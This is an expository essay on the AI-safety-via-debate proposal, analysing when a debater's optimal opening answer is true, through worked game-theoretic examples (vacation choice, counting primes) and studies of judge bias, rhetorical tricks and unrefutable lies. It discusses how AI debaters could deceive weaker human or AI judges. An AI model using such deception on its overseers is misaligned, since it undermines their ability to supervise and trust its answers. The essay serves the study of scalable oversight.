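# Why the First Debater's Best Opening Answer in AI Debate Is Claimed to Be True

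## The debate game and the claim about its first move

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check by themselves. Two systems answer the same question and argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks one winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hope that a debater trained only to win will do best by opening with a true answer.

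AI debate grew out of a problem with learning from human approval. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so engineers can train the robot on that person's judgements. This stops working when an answer contains a mistake too subtle for the person to see. A second AI system could point out the mistake, but its criticism may also be mistaken, as may any criticism of that criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving recalled that he had first imagined a module to explain answers, another to explain the explanations, and no clear end to the series. Then AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became a very strong player. Irving saw that if each module looked for flaws in the one before it, the series became a two-player game, and machine learning had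 just proved very good at such games.

### The rules

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The judge needs instructions in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest, for example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

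The game differs from a school debate or a trial in two ways. First, each debater chooses what to argue for instead of being assigned a side, and no debater earns a reward for defending a falsehood as such. Second, a debater doesn't have to reply to everything. If Bob has made five arguments, Alice wins if she shows that one of them is flawed. Irving and colleagues need this rule because it lets a short exchange stand in for a very large body of possible argument, but they concede that human judges may find it unnatural and may still believe Bob's other four points.

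This section calls the first debater Alice and the second Bob, as the paper's own examples do. Alice's opening answer is the one she commits to before any arguing starts. The 2018 rules leave open whether Bob hears it before giving his own, but in the paper's main example he does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) restates the game in formal terms, has the debaters choose their answers simultaneously, and treats the sequential order as a variant. The claim about the first move is easiest to follow in the sequential version, where Alice must pick an answer knowing that Bob will hear it and look for the best way to beat it.

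Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). If Alice has a 70% chance of winning, Bob has a 30% chance, and they never both prefer one outcome to another. So the debaters gain nothing by cooperating, and Bob has a strong incentive to expose any flaws in Alice's answer.

Under optimal play, each debater makes the best possible move at every point, given that the other does too. In a game with turns, these moves can be found by working backwards from the end, a method Turocy and von Stengel call backward induction. It first identifies the final statement the last speaker would choose, then the statement the previous speaker would choose knowing what is coming, and so on back to the opening answer. Nobody could do this for debates in English, because there are far too many possible statements, but the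 method defines the values that the claim is about. The value of each opening answer Alice might give is her chance of winning if both debaters play optimally from there on. Kovařík and Carey use the same idea when they split the game into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Once the answers are fixed, the argument that follows has a definite value, so a debater choosing an answer can treat all the later argument as a single number.

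Irving and colleagues mostly use the term Nash equilibrium instead. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. They prefer this broader term because the debaters speak at the same time in some variants, and because a model of limited capacity may in effect play without full information even when it has the whole transcript. The choice of term matters little for the plain turn-taking game, because each player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

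### Why the opening answer matters most

The debate is used for training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, it is enough to stop once the debaters have stated their answers. A user asks a question and takes the system's first move as the answer.

In the interview, Irving called this shortcut "not the strongest thing you could do". With a second model that predicts how a human judge would rule, the system could first play out a thousand debates with itself and base its answer on the results, much as a Go program explores many continuations before it moves. Or the user could judge the debate, following a few lines of argument to learn the reasons along with the answer. But the shortcut takes the least work, and Irving suggested it for a system that acts on its own and must decide at every step what to do next.

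The same reasoning covers answers too long to debate line by line. In Irving's example, Alice and Bob each write a book of a few hundred pages and debate which is better. If Bob can find a malicious argument buried in the middle of Alice's book and show it to the judge, Alice loses, so her best first move is to write the best book she can. After training, the user simply asks for the book.

All of this depends on the opening answer being true, or at least as good as the debater can make it. During training, an opponent is rewarded for attacking a false opening, but in use there may be no opponent. If some false openings win, training would teach the system to give them, and a user who reads only the first move would never see the objection.

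### Alaska, Bali and the passport

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice opens with Alaska, and the judge cannot yet tell whether a better destination exists. Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who had to rule at this point would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans toward Alaska again. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again.

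The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that another statement could not change the judge's mind. It should not stop just because the judge feels confident. The judge may have felt quite sure of Bali after Bob's first answer because they had forgotten about passports, then quite sure of Alaska after Alice's reply because they didn't know about the expedited service.

Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had said that Hawaii was better. Irving and colleagues hold that she should lose, even though Hawaii might well beat both other places, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and by switching she admits defeat. They grant that this rule would be unnatural among people who learn from each other as they talk. The rule also means that Alice cannot treat her opening answer as a first guess to repair later. When Irving and colleagues tested a version of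 the game on images of handwritten digits, a lying debater did much better if it could change its story along the way.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example to make a small argument about the first move. The argument assumes that the judge cannot survey all the world's destinations but can correctly rank any two. If Alice opens with anything short of the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. The debate takes two statements, and the judge makes a single comparison. Bob does the searching instead of the judge, and he has to know of a better place whenever there is one.

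A debate can be this short because it follows only one line through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. The right opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can tell who won by counting the score.

In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *AI Safety via Debate*, a reader raised a fair objection to the vacation example by asking why Alice would bring up the passport if she knew that a strong counterargument was available. Irving, in a reply that someone else posted for him, called the example "overly simple" and suggested keeping its short format but replacing the counterarguments with more realistic ones. The objection can be extended to Alice's opening. If Bob's remark about expedited service really settles the matter, then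 Alaska was a losing answer, and an Alice who played optimally would never have given it. The four statements show debaters still making the kind of mistakes that training should remove. The example does not show what optimal debaters would say to each other after two excellent openings.

### The central claim

The vacation argument assumes that when Alice's answer is bad, Bob can get the judge to see it. This is a safe assumption for destinations that the judge can compare in pairs, but it is hard to justify for questions in general. For those, Irving and colleagues rely on what they call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

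"AI Safety via Debate" explains the intuition with a guessing game. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent another explanation that fits everything said so far, while Alice only has to look at the picture. Each debater may show the judge one pixel of the photograph, so the dispute can end in something the judge can check. The researchers played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult. This is thin evidence, because the play was informal and the question always ends in a visible fact.

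*AI Safety via Debate* describes three further hopes if its central claim is true. First, at every Nash equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, looking for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. Second, ordinary training through self-play would find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The worry is a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then lose to one that starts lying again. Third, the debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as AI trained without any safety measures, so developers would have no reason to prefer the unsafe kind. The claim about Alice's opening answer is part of the first hope.

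Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved any of this for human judges. They write that whether the central claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. One of their worries is that Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes and that Bob could not argue the judge out of. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, warns that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements. A year later, Irving went through the argument that lying is hard, that telling the truth is therefore the winning move, and that debate would therefore produce a system with the right values, and added, "Those are large assumptions."

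The assumptions seem safer for some questions than for others. Kovařík and Carey contrast solving a system of equations, where it is straightforward to tell which debater won, with choosing between two immigration policies, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. A lie may also have a flaw that Bob could expose in principle but could not find in any reasonable time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the original theoretical result, in which optimal debate solves a very large class of problems, requires Bob to work out which of Alice's supporting claims is false, and that this can take far more computation than Alice spent making them. The result still holds because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. Under later protocols, honesty provably wins for debaters with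 limited power, but only on restricted classes of problems.

### What the rules leave open

Even if one grants the central claim, the step to a true opening answer needs three rules that the 2018 paper does not fix.

The judge default is the rule for who wins when neither side has shown a flaw by the end of the debate. Telling the judge to pick whoever said the most useful true thing works when the judge can tell who that is. If the debate ends with the matter still in doubt, the judge needs another rule. In the vacation example, the winner would be whoever made the last unanswered point.

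The debater who carries the burden of proof must establish a point or lose. In the paper's vacation example, Alice and Bob each defend a destination. In another example, only Alice makes a claim, about how many prime numbers lie below a large number. She has to keep justifying it in smaller and smaller pieces, while Bob only has to say which piece is false. If Alice carries the burden, she can lose with a true answer that she cannot demonstrate to the judge, but if Bob carries it, she can win with a false answer whose flaw he cannot locate.

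The tie rule determines who wins when both debaters give the same answer or equally good ones. The paper allows identical answers but gives no rule for scoring them, while Kovařík and Carey's model breaks ties at random. Suppose Alice opens with the best destination and Bob repeats it. If ties go to Alice, the best destination is her only winning opening. If ties go to Bob, she loses whatever she says, so the game gives her no reason to prefer the truth.

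## From refutable lies to a true first answer

Alice can lack a reason to tell the truth even when no two answers tie. Suppose Bob has a winning reply to every opening, true or false. Alice then loses whatever she says, so she gains nothing by telling the truth. The premise that every lie is refutable doesn't rule out this case, because it covers only lies. To conclude that Alice does best by opening with the truth, we also need an assumption about how true answers fare, and either assumption can fail without the other.

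### The value of an opening

The value v(a) of an opening answer a is Alice's chance of winning under optimal play after she gives it. Her best opening is the answer with the highest value. A false answer is refutable when Bob has a line of argument that beats it whatever Alice says, so v(a) = 0. A true answer is defensible when Alice has a line of argument that wins whatever Bob says, so v(a) = 1. Values in between arise when the judge might rule either way on the same transcript.

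Suppose a question has one true answer and two false ones, and three values give Alice's chance of winning with each, starting with the true answer. If the values are (1, 0, 0), Alice always wins with the truth and always loses with either lie, so she tells the truth. If they are (0, 0, 0), both lies are as refutable as before, but Bob can beat the truth too. An optimal Alice might then give any of the three answers, and training doesn't push her toward the true one. If they are (0.5, 0.6, 0), Bob can always beat one of the lies, but the other wins 60% of debates and the truth only 50%, so an optimal Alice lies.

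So the exact condition for a true opening is that the best true answer has a higher value than the best false one:

max v(a) over true answers > max v(a) over false answers

When this holds, every optimal opening is true, however low the values are. With (0.1, 0, 0), Alice loses nine debates in ten, but telling the truth is still her best strategy. When the two sides of the condition are equal, an optimal Alice may tell the truth or not. The condition also concerns only the best true answer. If a question has several true answers, Alice will give the one most likely to win, which may not be the most informative.

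Refutability and defensibility together are more than the condition requires. It is enough that every lie has value 0 and the truth has some chance of winning, or that the truth always wins and every lie has some chance of losing. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee of the second kind. Under their protocol, a true answer always wins if Alice can break it down in a suitable way, and a false answer loses at least a certain share of debates, which may be small.

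*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which tries to lay out the full argument that debate-trained AI is safe, requires that both debaters be honest when each is playing its best response. It paraphrases this as no dishonest answer earning a higher reward. The paraphrase is weaker than the requirement. The game with values (0, 0, 0) satisfies the paraphrase because no lie earns more than the truth, but Alice has no reason to be honest in that game.

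The size of the gap matters too. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will reach optimal play, so debate has to work for debaters who are only close to it. Suppose that after training, Alice's real chance of winning is within 0.05 of v(a) for every opening a. The true answer then still gives her the best chance if the gap is more than 0.1, but with a smaller gap, errors of that size could give a lie a better chance.

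### Counting primes up to 16

The prime-counting example from "AI safety via debate" satisfies both premises, and a small case can be checked by hand. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. She then gives a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob names a half whose count he says is false. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

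There are six primes up to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice opens with 7.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

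After four halvings the judge has one number to check, 15, which Alice counted as prime. It is three times five, so she loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but two correct counts cannot add up to a wrong total. At every stage at least one of her counts for the two halves is therefore wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. He can do the same against any other wrong opening, so all of them have value 0.

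Now suppose Alice opens with 6. She says there are four primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16, and both counts are correct. If Bob names 9–16, she says there is one prime in 9–12 and one in 13–16, again correctly. If he goes on to 9–12, then 11–12, then 12, he reaches a number that Alice has said is not prime, and the judge agrees with her. The debate can end at any of the sixteen numbers, and she is right about each. Bob has no winning reply, so v(6) = 1.

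The judge has only added four pairs of small numbers and tested one number for primality. If the range were all the numbers up to about a billion, the debate would take thirty halvings instead of four. Bob can refute a lie because the counts have to add up and he knows the right ones. Alice can defend the truth because she can supply a correct count at every stage and the judge makes no mistake about the last number.

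Alice's incentive to tell the truth depends on how well Bob can find her lies. Suppose he cannot count primes and guesses a half each time, and Alice has planted one false claim at 15. He reaches it in one of sixteen debates on average, so her lie is worth 15/16. The truth is worth 1, so the exact condition still holds, but for the range up to a billion the gap would shrink to about one in a billion, too small for any training process to detect. Later protocols deal with flaws that Bob knows must exist but cannot find.

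### Theorem 1 and its assigned sides

Irving and colleagues extend the idea far beyond prime numbers by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, H can answer only the questions it can work out itself. If Alice can make one statement, H can also settle questions where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If Bob can reply, Alice's statement has to hold up against every possible reply, which extends the range of questions again, and each further statement adds another layer of questions.

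If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches a class called PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, as well as counting primes. Theorem 1 is the claim that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

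The proof takes two steps. A standard textbook result allows one to write any PSPACE question q as a formula that is true exactly when the answer is "yes":

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

We can then read the formula as a game. Alice makes the choices that begin "there is", Bob makes the ones that begin "for every", and H decides the winner. If the answer is "yes", Alice can win by always choosing a statement that keeps the rest of the formula true. If the answer is "no", Bob can win by always choosing one that keeps it false. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

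Alice also gives no opening answer in this game. She argues for "yes" on every question and loses when the correct answer is "no", so the judge learns the answer from who wins. This works for someone who sees the whole debate, but a user who stops after Alice's first move would get "yes" to every question.

Experiments that assign sides have the same limitation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigned each human debater an answer to defend, so one of them always argued for the correct answer. Win rates from such debates estimate v(a) for the assigned openings but don't show which opening a debater would choose. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did let language models choose a stance, and when the judge had no particular persona, the models very rarely defended a stance contrary to their prior beliefs. But the questions were matters of opinion, so there was no true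 answer to choose.

### Letting Alice choose her side

A small change turns Theorem 1 into a claim about opening answers. Before the argument begins, Alice says "yes" or "no". If she says "yes", the game goes ahead as in the theorem. If she says "no", the debaters swap roles, so that Bob makes the "there is" choices and Alice the "for every" choices. The formula, the judge and the order of the choices stay the same.

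For example, Irving and colleagues point out that two players can debate whether Go is a win for the first player by playing a game. Alice always moves first when sides are assigned, but in the converted version she says which side has the winning position and then has to play that side.

If the true answer is "yes", whoever has the "there is" role can force a win. Alice has that role if she opens with "yes", so v(yes) = 1. If she opens with "no", Bob has it, so v(no) = 0. When the true answer is "no", the values are reversed. In both cases, Alice's only winning opening is the true answer.

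The two openings cannot both lose, unlike those in the game with values (0, 0, 0), because one side can always force a win in a finite game where players take turns and see every earlier move, and where there is no chance and no draw. To show this, we can label each finished debate with its winner and work backwards one statement at a time. Each earlier position gets the name of the debater whose turn it is if they can move to a position labelled with their own name, and otherwise it gets their opponent's name. The starting position eventually gets a name too, and that debater can force a win.

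Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, reach the same conclusion by logic. In their model, one debater always argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. The statement that one debater can win whatever the other does is the negation of the same statement about the other debater, so exactly one of them can guarantee a win.

If Bob can refute "yes", then Alice can open with "no" and use Bob's refutation as her own defence. So when there are two possible answers and the debaters' roles are interchangeable, refuting one answer is enough to defend the other. This requires Alice to be able to do whatever Bob can, which is one reason Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong and suggest using the same network for both.

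With more than two possible answers, the fact that Bob can refute every lie does not guarantee that the true answer wins. Suppose Alice must say how many primes there are up to 16 and Bob may only deny her answer. Each of the seventeen possible counts, from 0 to 16, starts its own win-or-lose game, and Bob might be able to win all of them, because Alice can never take the denying side. A designer could avoid this by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are more than eight, and five would settle the count. But most questions people want to ask an AI system do not come with a list of possible answers to narrow down.

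The argument about forced wins also holds for any judge, including a bad one. If the judge always rules for whoever argues "no", then "no" is the only winning opening on every question. The true answer wins in Theorem 1 only because the proof picks an H that fits the question. A human judge's H consists of whatever that person knows, notices and believes, and nobody picks it to fit the question.

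### Why "harder to lie" is not enough

For human judges, the case rests on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Refutability is a stronger premise, because it requires that Bob can beat every lie. The central claim could hold for nearly every lie, and Bob might still be unable to beat one in a thousand. Alice needs only one such lie, and a debater trained to win will look for it. The exact condition therefore concerns the best false answer, not the average one.

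The central claim also leaves out how hard it is to defend the truth, because both things it compares involve lies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* restates the 2018 hypothesis as the idea that, in the limit of optimal debate, lies are easier to refute than the truth. This version compares false openings with true ones, as the exact condition requires. If judges also vote against any debater caught in a lie, then optimal debaters never lie. The human debaters in that study were strong but still made mistakes, such as misreading the story they were debating.

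The central claim alone does not establish defensibility. Suppose Alice opens with the truth and Bob attacks it. If his attack is false, it is a lie that Alice can refute as long as she still has a turn. But Bob can also attack with something true. For example, Alaska is colder on average than Bali, and saying so might turn a judge against Alaska even if it is the better destination all things considered. The central claim does not help Alice here, because Bob has not lied. Defensibility therefore also requires the assumption that she can always get the judge to give Bob's true points their proper weight.

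Refutability seems to be the weaker of the two premises in practice, at least for current models, which are far from optimal play. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorted the errors of AI judges into endorsements of a wrong answer, which are failures of refutability, and rejections of a correct one, which are failures of defensibility. Endorsements made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats. In one set of 120 debates, the judge was wrong 8.3% of the time, always by endorsing a wrong answer. In a set of 988, it endorsed a wrong answer in 14.9% of debates and rejected a correct one in 7.5%. The last three percentages are shares of all debates, so they depend on how many of the answers were wrong. Estimating the value of a lie would require dividing the endorsements by the number of wrong answers alone.

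### Judges who already believe the lie

Irving and colleagues' most direct worry about refutability is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. Bob's argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game believes that 1 is prime but is right about everything else. Alice opens with 7, counting 1 as a prime, and splits the range accordingly. Wherever Bob takes the debate, it ends at a number about which Alice and the judge agree, so the false answer wins. If she opens with the true answer, 6, Bob names 1–8, then 1–4, then 1–2, then 1. Alice says that 1 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. Conceding that 1 is prime would not help, because she would have to leave out a real prime somewhere else to keep her total at 6, and Bob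 would go there instead. This mistake about one number in sixteen makes v(7) = 1 and v(6) = 0, so both premises fail. Optimal play does not prevent this, because better debaters more reliably find the number that the judge gets wrong.

Human errors are less rigid than this, and a good argument may change a person's mind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true and a false statement related to it. Before the debate 41.3% of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Accuracy did not improve when an AI adviser argued for one side without an opponent, so the opponent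 does help. But the false side still won more than 40% of the time, far above a value of 0.

AI judges did worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it still chose the lie it started out believing about four times in five. A debater who knew these judges' beliefs would do best to open with the lie. However, a model may stick to an instructed belief more firmly than a person sticks to their own, and these debaters had no special training in refutation.

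*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found more encouraging results on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm views. With debate, human judges, some with mainstream beliefs and some sceptical, reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. How well the same kind of lie works seems to vary considerably with the topic and the judges, so refutability has to be checked case by case.

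Irving and colleagues believe that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can do, but they do not know whether people are above that level. In case people are below it, they suggest majority votes, clearer instructions, practice, giving more weight to better judges, or restricting debate to questions that people judge well. When Carro and colleagues had groups of people vote, with more weight for more confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting did not significantly improve the results of panels of AI judges.

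They also report a result that they think could challenge the central claim. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer gave it up in only 17.7%. But no debater in these panels was lying or trying to refute a lie. The judges were largely giving way to the majority, and the pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models. The result is evidence about how to organise a jury and bears only indirectly on whether Bob can beat a false opening.

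Debaters may also sway judges through presentation alone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an opening piece of information chosen to influence how judges interpreted the rest. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Since the tricks helped either side, they don't by themselves give a lie a higher value than the truth. The study also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the trick to the judge, which an optimal Bob would have good reason to do.

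### Concepts the judge does not have

A judge may have no false beliefs about a subject and still not know enough to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that a certain lemma is the first mistake. Bob says that the lemma follows from earlier results. They come to agree on three statements about "free functors", "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints", but Alice denies a fourth that follows from them. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows, and rules for Bob. Alice can't switch to denying the other three, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

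Here Bob refutes a false opening in front of a judge who doesn't understand the words, so a refutation can sometimes succeed even when the judge lacks a concept. It works because the judge can check the last step by its form alone. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody has reduced to rules, and a judge can't check those mechanically. Irving and colleagues add that some arguments may need methods of reasoning that the judge doesn't yet accept. The debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible.

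This is mainly a threat to defensibility. Suppose the true answer to a question rests on an idea the judge cannot grasp, while a false answer rests on familiar ideas. Even if Bob can beat the false answer by finding a simple contradiction in it, he may also beat the true one by asking for a justification that Alice cannot make the judge understand. That is the game with values (0, 0, 0). If he cannot beat the false answer, the outcome is worse, because Alice's best opening is then the false answer. Irving and colleagues worry much more about debates that end in a successful lie than about ones that end in an honest admission of ignorance, and the premise about lies does not determine which of these a particular judge will get.

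### Evidence that has to be combined

Many true answers rest on a large number of separate pieces of evidence, none decisive. The rule that Bob needs to expose only one flaw suits a proof better than a body of evidence. A conclusion backed by fifty studies may be sound even if one of them is bad. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice should state how confident she is in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated it. They also suggest that she summarise all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. Summarising works exactly when the parts combine by addition, as the prime counts do, but they are unsure about other cases.

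Li and colleagues work through a case in which the majority of the evidence decides. Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption is sound, and the judge will accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose she says that two thirds of them do, when in fact fewer than half do. Then she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, and those are among the two thirds she listed as support. Bob picks one of the listed papers at random, without needing to know which are bad, and the judge checks it. His chance of catching her is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or a quarter, so she wins with the lie at most three quarters of the time. If her claim is true and two thirds of the papers really do support it, she wins every time.

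Close calls cause trouble. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. The true answer is that most do, but a single bad paper among the 50 would erase the majority, and a random check would almost never find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors. Alice then loses even when she honestly says that 50 papers support the assumption.

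Li and colleagues do not spell out what she should say instead, but her options can be calculated. Suppose the rule requires a margin at least as wide as the one in the two-thirds example. With 99 papers, Alice then has to claim at least 66 for whichever side she takes. If she truthfully says that most papers support the assumption, she has to add 16 false claims to the 50 true ones, and a Bob who checks one at random catches her 24% of the time. If she says that most do not, she has to add 17 false claims to the 49 true ones, and he catches her 26% of the time. The true opening is worth about 0.76 and the false one about 0.74, so the condition holds by less than two percentage points, and Alice has to exaggerate her evidence to win with either. If Bob does know which papers are bad, he beats both answers every time.

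Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural and think one should distrust any argument that fails if one of its many human judgements is wrong. A human judge who assessed all 99 papers could also get the majority wrong by making one mistake.

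## What the judge decides when no flaw has been shown

A debate has a fixed length, so it may end before Alice has shown the judge enough to establish her answer or Bob has shown anything wrong with it. The judge still has to name a winner, and the judge default determines who that is. Both debaters know the default before they start, so it affects which answer Alice gives.

### Four kinds of opening

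Suppose the judge makes no mistake about anything the debaters show. A true answer is provable in the time allowed if, whatever Bob attacks, Alice can bring the debate to a point that the judge can check and that settles the dispute in her favour. A false answer is refutable in the time allowed if, whatever Alice says, Bob can bring the debate to a point where the judge sees a flaw. Some true answers are unprovable and some false ones are unrefutable because the debate ends too soon, and the judge's default verdict matters only for these.

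The table gives Alice's chance of winning with each kind of opening under three simple defaults.

| Judge default | True, provable | True, unprovable | False, refutable | False, unrefutable | The truth is strictly best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefuted claims stand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Bob can refute every false answer |
| Unproved claims fall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alice can prove some true answer |
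| Draw | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | either of these conditions holds |

None of the three defaults makes a lie better than every true answer, but a lie can tie with the truth. If the judge accepts unrefuted claims, an unrefutable lie is worth as much as the truth. If the judge rejects unproved claims, no lie wins, but an unprovable truth doesn't win either, so Alice has no reason to prefer it. Ties are dangerous because the real judge is not perfect. If a lie and the truth are both worth 1 in theory, and the judge finds the lie slightly more plausible, the lie is the better opening in practice.

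The draw looks like the best of the three, since it favours the truth whenever either of the other two does. But it makes the gap smaller. A provable truth beats an unrefutable lie by ½ instead of 1, and an unprovable truth beats refutable lies also by ½. That is still far more than the 0.1 that debaters with errors of 0.05 need.

Cutting the prime-counting game short shows how these values arise. Alice again says how many primes there are up to 16, but now she halves the range only twice, and then the judge tests one number of Bob's choosing. So the debate ends on a block of four numbers (1–4, 5–8, 9–12 or 13–16) for which Alice has given a count. Every block contains both a prime and a number that isn't prime, so Bob can refute a count of 0 by naming a prime and a count of 4 by naming a number that isn't prime. But one test cannot refute a count of 1, 2 or 3. Alice can therefore open with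 any total from 4 to 12, give each block a count from 1 to 3, and never be refuted.

The true total, 6, is one of these nine. She can't prove it, because testing one number doesn't establish that 13–16 contains exactly one prime. If the judge accepts any claim that hasn't been refuted, all nine totals are worth 1. If the judge rejects any claim that hasn't been proved, all seventeen possible totals are worth 0. If the judge declares a draw, the nine are worth ½ and the other eight are worth 0. None of these defaults makes 6 a better opening than the rest of the nine.

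If the judge will accept a range, though, Alice can do better by saying that there are between 4 and 12 primes. She claims that every block contains at least one prime and at least one other number. Bob picks a block and denies one of the two claims about it, Alice names a number that proves it, and the judge tests that number, so she always wins. If the judge rejects unproved claims, or if undecided debates are draws, this vague answer therefore works better for Alice than any exact one. If the judge accepts unrefuted claims, it works no better than a made-up figure such as 9. Giving Alice the burden of proof protects the judge from lies, but it also pushes her toward true answers that give the user less information.

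### Supporting a claim and finding a flaw

Lawyers have long needed a rule for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites Gaskins, who described the burden of proof as a rule for "drawing inferences from lack of knowledge". He complained that it encourages advocates to argue that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong. If the judge accepts unrefuted claims, Alice wins by the same argument when she tells a lie that nobody can refute.

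The burden of proof in a debate covers both supporting a claim, by giving reasons for it until the judge can check them, and locating a flaw, by pointing to the particular place where an argument goes wrong. A debater can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, Bob may know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the mistake. Alice may know that a theorem is true but be unable to explain the proof in the time she has.

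The 2018 rules divide the work of supporting and attacking claims between the debaters step by step. In the prime-counting game, Bob chooses which count to attack and needs only one flaw to win, while Alice supports the count he chooses. Neither can win by insisting that the other do all the work. The judge may also punish a debater for a misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. Bob can therefore win by finding a flaw without showing that his own answer is right.

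Alice loses the vacation debate when she switches from Alaska to Hawaii because she has stopped supporting Alaska and hasn't identified anything wrong with Bali.

Under the 2018 rules, a debater's silence counts as an admission in some cases but not in others. Once Alice has shown that one of Bob's arguments is flawed, her silence about the others does not count against her. In the game with the hidden photograph, however, Alice can state the colour of a pixel, and if Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal that pixel and win. Irving and colleagues therefore read his decision not to reveal it as an admission that she is telling the truth. Letting unrefuted claims stand by default is safe in this game because Bob can see the whole photograph and a single pixel is enough to expose the lie.

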